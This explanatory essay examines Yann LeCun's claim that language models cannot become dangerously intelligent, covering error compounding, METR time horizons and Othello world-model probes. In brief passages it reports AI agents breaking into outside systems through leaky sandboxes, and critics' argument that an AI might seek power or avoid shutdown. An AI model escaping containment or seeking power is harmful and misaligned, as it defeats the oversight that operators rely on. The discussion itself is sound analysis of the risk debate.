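# Yann LeCun's argument that language models cannot become dangerously intelligent

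## What does Yann LeCun claim about language models and danger?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the basis of nearly all current artificial intelligence. LeCun argues that large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, will not reach human-level intelligence, and that people have no reason to fear a catastrophe from them, meaning mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or extinction. He expects other kinds of machine to match human intelligence one day, and he thinks engineers can make those safe.

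### Tokens, agents and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, engineers split an enormous quantity of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feed it to the network one stretch at a time. For each stretch, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a very large number of these corrections, the network learns grammar, facts, programming conventions and much else, because all of these help in predicting the next token.

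LeCun had spent years trying to train networks by prediction on video. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), his published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said he was surprised that such a simple method worked so well on text. His explanation is that a language has a finite vocabulary, so a network can give each possible next word its own probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

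To write text, software runs the network on a prompt, picks a token according to the probabilities the network computes, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process with the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. After this training, a network only continues text, so companies train it further. People write example answers or rate the network's outputs, and the training adjusts the parameters to make answers like the examples or the highly rated outputs more likely. A computer can check outputs that are programs or mathematical proofs.

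Some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. LeCun told Manyika that these are "no longer pure LLMs". He sometimes uses "LLM" for the bare next-token predictor and sometimes for the commercial products built on it, and an objection to the predictor may not apply to the products.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Software carries out each action the model specifies and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next action. An agent's mistake can delete a file as well as mislead a reader. In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun complained that almost none of these systems can predict the outcome of their own actions (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University,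 2026).

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which he defined at Brown as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would result. For example, someone about to slide a full glass across a table can foresee that it would tip over the edge if pushed too far, so they don't push it that far. A system with such a predictor can plan by trying out sequences of imagined actions and carrying out the one whose predicted result is closest to a specified goal. Researchers who study the internals of language models use "world model" more loosely, for any internal representation of the situation a text describes. A network might well have that without the kind of predictor LeCun wants.

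### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun became known in the late 1980s for the convolutional neural network, a design that still underlies much of computer vision. He is a professor at New York University, and in 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to launch its AI research laboratory, FAIR. He stayed twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving.

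LeCun's stated reasons for leaving Meta concern research strategy. In June 2026 he told an audience in Paris that his new company began as a project inside FAIR with Zuckerberg's support, and that conditions worsened as Meta focused on catching up with competitors in language models, Observer reported. He decided he could move faster outside and found he could raise the money.

The company is Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, based in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a former engineering head at FAIR, is chief executive. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before counting the new money, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says it aims to build systems that understand the real world,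 have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". The intended uses are industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care.

So LeCun has a billion-dollar stake in the claim that language models are the wrong approach. He makes a similar charge against the heads of the leading laboratories, telling Axios in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Neither interest settles who is right, and LeCun held his views long before his company existed.

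### The argument, premise by premise

LeCun makes his case in pieces, across essays, lectures and interviews. Put together in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. Language models make errors that build up as their output gets longer, and they lack world models, the ability to plan, and lasting memory.
2. Scaling, which means more parameters, data and computing power, will therefore not bring them to human-level intelligence.
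3. A system below human level cannot cause a catastrophe.
4. Engineers can make the systems that replace language models safe by design.
5. Progress towards those systems will be gradual enough for people to find and correct faults along the way.

LeCun uses "human-level intelligence" to mean ability across the full range of tasks that people can learn. He avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. As evidence, he often points out that a cheap gadget beats nearly everyone at chess.

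LeCun argues that language models accumulate errors because they are autoregressive. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong token stays in the text on which all later tokens depend. He infers that long outputs will tend to drift away from correct answers. Separately, he told Manyika that companies can train a model on the common questions, but the number of possible questions is unlimited, and a system that seemed brilliant will produce nonsense on some unusual variant.

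LeCun's list of the abilities that language models lack has barely changed in years. In an October 2024 Wall Street Journal interview, he said that a house cat understands how physical things behave, has lasting memories, and can reason a little and plan ahead, and that current models can do none of this (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). The four aims of AMI Labs are close to the same list. According to Clark's (2024) summary of the interview, *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, LeCun attributed the models' appearance of reasoning to their "enormous memory capacity". This is compatible with his claim that they lack lasting memory, because a model's parameters hold a vast amount from training but normally stop changing once training ends, so the model doesn't learn from a conversation as a cat learns from touching a hot stove.

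LeCun has varied in how strongly he dismisses scaling. At Brown he said that the industry has staked hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". In January 2026 he warned of a "dead end" in a New York Times interview, which NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarised. By June, according to Observer, he allowed that better language models could be one path beyond present limits, though "kind of a slow way". The conclusion that LLMs cannot become dangerously intelligent depends on the stronger claim that they are a dead end.

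LeCun's argument that language models cannot become dangerously intelligent depends heavily on his claim that scaling will not take them to human level. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) records that on 22 June 2023 he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Toronto against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, with Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on the other side. In an interview before the debate, which The Hub published, LeCun called autoregressive LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". He said that anyone who believes scaling will take them to human level should conclude that the resulting systems would be unsafe too. He didn't believe it would, and bet that better designs would replace such models within five years. He therefore agrees with many of the people he was debating that language models would be unsafe if scaling took them to human level,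 so evidence that it could do so would make his own reasoning a cause for concern.

LeCun offers the least argument for the claim that AI below human level will not cause a catastrophe, and the statements below mostly assume it. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. That October, the Journal's interviewer asked him whether people should fear that AI would soon be powerful enough to be a hazard, and Mind Matters quotes his answer as "complete B.S." Two years later, he told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about extinction. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he was equally unworried by that summer's incidents in which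 AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and he blamed them on badly designed containment.

The cat comparison is a fair answer to the fear of a machine that outwits its makers at everything. It doesn't address a system that is worse than a cat at moving through a room but better than nearly any person at finding vulnerabilities in software. LeCun's own remark at Brown also fits poorly with the comparison. He said of agents that act without being able to predict the consequences that "it might be dangerous". He presumably meant ordinary accidents, but the size of a possible accident depends on what people connect the agent to, which has little to do with how far the agent is from human intelligence.

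LeCun's argument that the successors to language models can be safe predates ChatGPT. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in our ancestors. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, they argued, but AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence will serve whatever goals people set. As evidence that intelligence does not require a drive to dominate even in nature, they cited orangutans, which live largely alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. LeCun repeated the point in 2023, saying that engineers would build machines with no desire to dominate.

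Critics usually reply that a machine with a harmless goal might still seek power, because money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence supplies the means and never the goal, which is true but doesn't address the critics' worry about the means.

LeCun's confidence also rests on engineering. He wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as he said in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Fine-tuning, the further training described above, changes how likely a model is to produce certain outputs, but an unusual prompt may still draw out a bad one. In the design he favours, a system would plan its actions subject to guardrails, terms that rule out harmful plans whatever the task. In 2023 he told The Hub that nobody had built such a system and "we don't know if it works",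 but a few sentences later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. In March 2026 he promised only that AMI's systems would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable", according to a report carried by the Singapore Economic Development Board.

He also has a fallback argument that if engineers can't make such machines safe, people won't build them. He cites the nuclear-powered car and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-propelled spacecraft, both of which people gave up. I don't think Orion helps him much, since a 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space had a good deal to do with its end, and that treaty required governments to agree. Whether rival companies would stop voluntarily depends on institutions, so a sound design for a world model wouldn't settle it.

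LeCun told The Hub that superhuman intelligence would not be "an event" in which someone switches on a machine that instantly surpasses humanity. He said builders would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), turn them off when necessary and improve them step by step. He compared this to making turbojets safe, and said that asking for a proof of safety now was like asking for proof in 1930 that turbojets were safe, before anyone had a working engine.

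Gradual progress helps if faults show up while systems are still weak, the sandbox contains them, and the people in charge act on what they see. Aviation met these conditions, and no single crash could have ended it. By October 2026 LeCun was describing OpenAI's sandboxes as "leaky and horribly designed". He means this as a criticism of OpenAI, and it may be no more than that, but the containment he had counted on in 2023 had failed at a leading laboratory.

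### How likely he thinks catastrophe is

LeCun says that any guess is a wild one, but that an AI doomsday is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In the same article, Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. Hinton agrees that such numbers are guesses.

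LeCun's comparison with nuclear war sets only an upper limit on the risk, and that limit depends on how likely one thinks nuclear war is. Someone who puts the chance of nuclear war at five per cent over the century could accept "a lot less" and still be left with a risk worth a great deal of effort to reduce. His other remarks, such as "zero concerns", suggest that he means something far smaller, but they describe how worried he is and don't imply that he puts the probability at zero.

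### What he does not claim

LeCun calls AI tools powerful and, according to Observer, accepts that LLMs are already highly capable at coding.

LeCun also accepts that people can do harm with AI. Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019 that it "almost certainly will" become a weapon, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command. Their essay rules out an accidental takeover by AI, not catastrophe in general, a distinction that readers of LeCun's more sweeping remarks can easily miss. In 2023 he called misuse a legitimate concern but argued that well-meaning people will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. This assumes that defence is no harder than attack, but their relative difficulty varies a lot from one weapon to another.

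LeCun told Manyika there is "no question" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and in 2023 he spoke of building systems with the potential for superhuman intelligence. He expects this to take longer than the leading laboratories do. At Brown he said that within five years the field might, at the very best, be convinced that it was on a good path.

LeCun does worry about some effects of AI. De Agostini reports that he told Fortune he fears regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals, more than extinction. He has also said that talk of extinction is making some high school students depressed, and that democracy will be in trouble if a handful of firms build everyone's AI assistants.

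Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three Turing laureates who isn't deeply concerned about the risks. By LeCun's account, Hinton grew alarmed in 2023 when he came to think that human-level machines might be about twenty years away rather than fifty or a hundred. That June, Bengio argued on stage in Toronto that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun disagrees with Hinton about the timing and about whether a more intelligent system would tend to dominate at all, a question that better forecasts wouldn't resolve.

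## Do small errors doom long outputs?

LeCun uses a formula to argue that a language model's errors build up as its output gets longer. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024, he said that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

His slide pictures all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers filling a small part of it. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text out of that part. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If the second token has the same chance whatever the first one was, both stay inside with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). For an answer of n tokens, this gives

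P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate is 1 per cent per token, the probability that a 100-token answer (roughly 75 words) is correct is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000. For an error rate of e, the probability halves roughly every ln 2 / e tokens, or about 70 tokens here.

By the same algebra, an error rate ten times lower allows an answer ten times longer with the same chance of success. The formula therefore sets no maximum length unless e has a floor that further training can't get below. LeCun argues separately that such a floor exists, based on the abilities he thinks language models lack.

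The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a token's chance of going wrong is the same whatever text came before it. It also assumes that nothing repairs an error once the text has left the correct part of the tree. By September 2025, LeCun's slide for a seminar at New York University included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Those words don't cover repair, perhaps because he defines the set of correct answers so that no continuation can make a text correct once it has left the set.

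Under that definition, e covers only mistakes that no continuation could fix. A model may write a false step in a proof, then write that the step is false and replace it. The finished proof can be correct, so the false step never took the text out of the correct part of the tree. Unfixable mistakes may be much rarer than visible slips, and nobody can estimate their rate by counting the slips.

### Adding repair

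A small change to the model shows how much depends on repair. Suppose a text is always either on track or derailed. At each step, a text on track derails with probability e, and a derailed text recovers with probability r. If p is the probability of being on track now, the probability one step later is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

Over many steps, p settles at r / (e + r), the value that the expression leaves unchanged. For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95 per cent. The gap between p and this value is multiplied by 0.79 at each step, so p is very close to 95 per cent after 20 steps and stays there however long the text gets. LeCun's formula is the case where r is zero.

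This helps only if repairs are frequent compared with errors. If the repair rate r is 0.001 and the error rate e is still 0.01, the share of time on track falls to 9 per cent. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as an agent emailing a confidential file to the wrong person. If one step in 10,000 goes wrong in that way, LeCun's formula applies again with e = 0.0001, and the chance of a run without such a mistake drops to half after about 6,900 steps.

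Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured something close to a recovery rate. Li gave three models 500 school mathematics problems each, then asked each model to check its own wrong answers, 346 in all, without outside help. The models corrected between 17 and 29 per cent of them at the first attempt. With up to three rounds of checking, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 per cent, while DeepSeek's model, the most accurate of the three, corrected only 20 per cent.

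These figures aren't values of r, because they count corrections per answer, made on request. The experiment started only from wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often checking makes a right answer wrong. All three models were old by 2026, and DeepSeek's made only 30 errors. Still, Li found recovery well above zero even without outside help.

The gap between the models may matter more for LeCun's case. By the models' own labelling, most of GPT-3.5's errors were arithmetic mistakes, while most of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer errors, but that those errors are deeper and harder to fix. If so, r falls along with e as models improve, and reliability improves less than it would if only e fell.

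Deployed systems have more ways to recover from errors than Li's models had. Many now write out long reasoning before they answer, which leaves room to revise, and an agent that runs a faulty program gets an error message back.

### Unequal tokens and outside checks

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that every token carries the same risk. They call a token "key" if getting it right depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge, as with a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and nearby words largely settle the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, their formula is

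P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

The error rate for ordinary tokens, e_non, is close to zero once there is enough context, so success depends mainly on k. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than the output's length, n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls only as a power of n, and if k stops growing, reliability levels off.

Their best measurement doesn't establish this. They cite work finding that about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is fixed, the number of these key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the output, and the chance of success still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token carried the same risk. With a 1 per cent error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 100-token answer would succeed 91 per cent of the time and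 a 10,000-token answer about once in 8,500 attempts.

k levels off only if a long text needs a limited number of critical decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this is true even of a book-length argument, and they cite a system that shrinks its context by 99 per cent with little loss of accuracy. This evidence is suggestive, but they describe their framework as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

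In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a short post published on a Stanford website in May 2026, Brando Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes systems that people use. Miranda proposes plotting success against output length for a language model working with a strict checker, such as Lean, a program that accepts or rejects mathematical proofs. If the repair model fits the curve better than LeCun's formula does, Miranda argues, the useful comparison is between language models with and without a checker, and the case for abandoning language models weakens. The post reports no results.

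*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) gives LeCun partial support. It proves that the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with length, using a more forgiving standard than an exact match. A paraphrase can count as correct, and small deviations use up a fixed tolerance. But the proof assumes that each step has at least some fixed chance of exceeding the tolerance. It also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, so it can't be evidence that models fail to repair their errors.

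The more useful part of Majumdar's paper is about where outside checks can help. In a program, whether a token is right depends mostly on nearby tokens, through matching brackets or variable types, so a checker that sees only the text so far can catch many errors soon after they occur. A poem's quality depends on how all its parts fit together, so a checker can't assess it halfway through. In Majumdar's analysis, checks that correct the text slow the decay but don't necessarily stop it. The supporting data are limited, since the paper illustrates the contrast with sequences of only 32 tokens from five datasets. If the contrast holds, LeCun's formula is least reliable for code, which is also what agents write to operate other computers.

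### Voting through a million steps

The most striking experiment against the formula appears in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025). It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, models that had to produce the whole solution did well up to five or six disks and then failed almost every time.

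In the new system, each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. Software then passes that position to a fresh call, so the model never has to handle the long history of earlier moves.

For each move, the software samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. It throws out answers that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, because the researchers found that such answers often came from confused reasoning.

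Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 0.99, the fraction (1 − p) / p is 1/99, so raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. With a lead of three, the software picks the wrong move about once in a million decisions, and the chance of a perfect run over 1,048,575 moves is about 34 per cent. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99 per cent. A lead of five would give about a 99 per cent chance of a perfect run over 100 million moves.

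The required lead in votes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, and the total computation grows slightly faster than the length. LeCun's formula still describes the whole run, but e is now the error rate after voting, which the software can make as small as the task requires.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model. Its error rate on single moves was low enough that the system could accept a move once it led by three votes, and the system got every move right.

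The method works only if software can split the task into separate steps. In this puzzle, the next move depends only on the disks' positions, which can be described briefly. If each call had to make many moves, two answers would rarely match in full, and the number of calls needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The software also needs a way to compare answers. It can easily check whether two proposed moves match, but two drafts of a legal argument will almost never match word for word, and deciding whether they amount to the same answer takes judgement. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, accepting the first answer to lead by four votes gives the right answer only about 16 per cent of the time.

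The researchers checked for repeated mistakes by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, one step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. They were testing whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, and they leave open which important problems can be divided up this way.

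LeCun could reply that this software amounts to the major redesign he called for. He has said that systems which choose among many candidate answers are no longer pure language models. But the researchers didn't change the language model itself, and the software around it is simple. We can't infer much about what people can build with a language model from a limit that applies only to the bare model.

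### What longer tasks show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tries to measure long tasks that can't easily be divided. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. One would expect errors to build up more in this kind of work than in the Towers of Hanoi.

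METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and uses their times to measure difficulty. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

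The first three values below come from the task suite that METR (2026) released in January, and the last two from its later measurements.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

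*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates are nearer four months. In March 2026, METR examined how its modelling choices affect its time-horizon estimates, and a correction that month lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the horizon grew roughly ninetyfold in under three years, between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

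If e had stayed fixed, LeCun's formula would predict roughly constant horizons. Models now either make far fewer errors per step or recover from more of them, and we can't tell which from the horizons.

Some of the growth may have been easier to achieve than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was at the start of that easier range, so the ninetyfold figure overstates how much ability improved.

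Comparing the 50 and 80 per cent horizons tests the formula more directly. If the error rate per unit of human time were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50 per cent one (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Kwa and colleagues found it roughly five times shorter. GPT-5's horizons on METR's original task suite, which the forum user tdko compared, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. A constant error rate that gives 80 per cent success at 25 minutes predicts about 29 per cent at 2 hours 17 minutes. The measured figure was 50 per cent, so success fell with length more slowly than the formula predicts.

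METR also reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, only a few per cent of these tasks should have come out the same way in all six runs.

So failures seem to depend heavily on the particular task, which counts against the assumption of independent errors at a constant rate. But running an agent again and taking a vote won't help if it fails a task every time, so the voting method that worked for the Towers of Hanoi would leave that third of GPT-5's tasks unsolved.

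METR (2026) warned in January against treating the horizons as precise. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that suite, so the value for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

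This uncertainty also makes it hard to compare recent growth in the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. Participants in a forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, noticed that the two had begun to diverge after growing together for years, and some suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50 per cent figures.

METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon, although that would be closer to the reliability LeCun has in mind. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. Under a constant error rate, a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent implies only about 14 minutes at 99 per cent, and less if the gap between horizons at different reliability levels stays as wide as METR has found it. An airline couldn't use a system that unreliable, but people who can check the result and retry without penalty, including those with bad intentions, might accept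 it.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

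This fits the idea that checking matters a great deal. Developers can train a model by trial and error on work that a computer can check, but they have no quick way to check whether it has chosen a good research direction.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do even in computing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. METR's own results support this view, since agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when they are graded on the quality of the whole work instead of by automated tests.

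Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the METR curve to tasks lasting months or years, but it doesn't show that errors compound token by token. Real work also involves unclear goals and knowledge that long-serving staff have and a model lacks. Either could cause the same shortfall even if the model made no more slips in a long task than in a short one.

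## Do language models form internal models of the world?

LeCun's claim that language models lack a world model is partly a dispute about what the term means. He uses it for a system that predicts the results of actions. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks use it more loosely, for any internal representation of a situation, and by that standard language models have many world models.

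LeCun could accept that a language model represents the situation it reads about, such as a chess position, and uses that representation to produce its output. His argument requires only that the representation is not coherent enough to predict the results of actions unlike those in its training data.

### Probing a network that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

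In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and each game was a list of squares in order of play. The model never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

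Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

A network might get the moves right by reconstructing the board internally, and researchers can look for such a reconstruction with a probe. As the network processes a list of moves, each layer computes a set of numbers called activations, 512 of them in this model. The researchers recorded the activations at one layer for many partial games and paired each set with the true board, which follows from the moves. They then trained the probe, a separate and much smaller classifier, to predict from the activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. If the probe gets the right answer on examples held back from its training, the activations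 must contain information about the board.

A probe is itself trained to read the board from the network's activations, so a powerful one might work out the board from a record of the moves even if the language model never did. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, whose activations also carry some record of the moves. A two-layer probe mislabelled 1.7 per cent of squares when it read the trained network's best layer, and about 25 per cent when it read the untrained network. So training had given the network something close to an internal representation of the board.

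A simpler probe, which could compute only weighted sums of the activations, never had an error rate below 20 per cent. This left some doubt about how much the stronger probe was computing itself rather than reading from the activations.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) resolved most of this by changing the labels. They trained the simple probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. The players alternate, so a black disc counts as "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. A weighted sum that detects black discs would have to reverse itself at every move, which it can't do. Since a weighted sum does very little computing, the network must have done nearly all the computation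 needed to reconstruct the board.

The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

### Editing the board

A network may contain information that it never uses. To test whether a network uses a supposed representation, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as they would expect if it did.

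Suppose a partial game leaves a white disc on square E6. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as black, while leaving the rest of the board unchanged. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from the original game. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the moves that would be legal if the disc were black. They counted an error for every legal move missing from the predictions and every illegal move included.

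Over 1,000 such tests, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. In another 1,000 tests with boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average was 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to such a board, so the network was applying something like the rules of the game to whatever board its activations represented, rather than matching edited positions to remembered ones.

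Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction to the activations, the one their probe had found for "mine" or "yours". This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the complete board appeared. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict them with a shortcut. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions. The network apparently has several ways of predicting legal moves, and only some of them use the board representation.

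So a network trained only to predict the next token in Othello games represents the board position and uses that representation. But Othello has fixed rules, a small board and no hidden information, and the 20 million training games covered the game very evenly.

### Routes through Manhattan

The best-known evidence for LeCun's view comes from a network that gives excellent directions without having learned a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and then a list of compass directions.

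One network, trained on the shortest routes, produced the true shortest path for 97 per cent of the pairs of places that were not in its training data. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations more than 90 per cent of the time. It had a world model by the standards of the early Othello work.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, exactly the same continuations should be possible. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10. Another network, trained on 91 million random walks through the streets, scored 0.50.

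The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The result included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether random mistakes could explain this, they added them to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes couldn't account for the errors in the first map.

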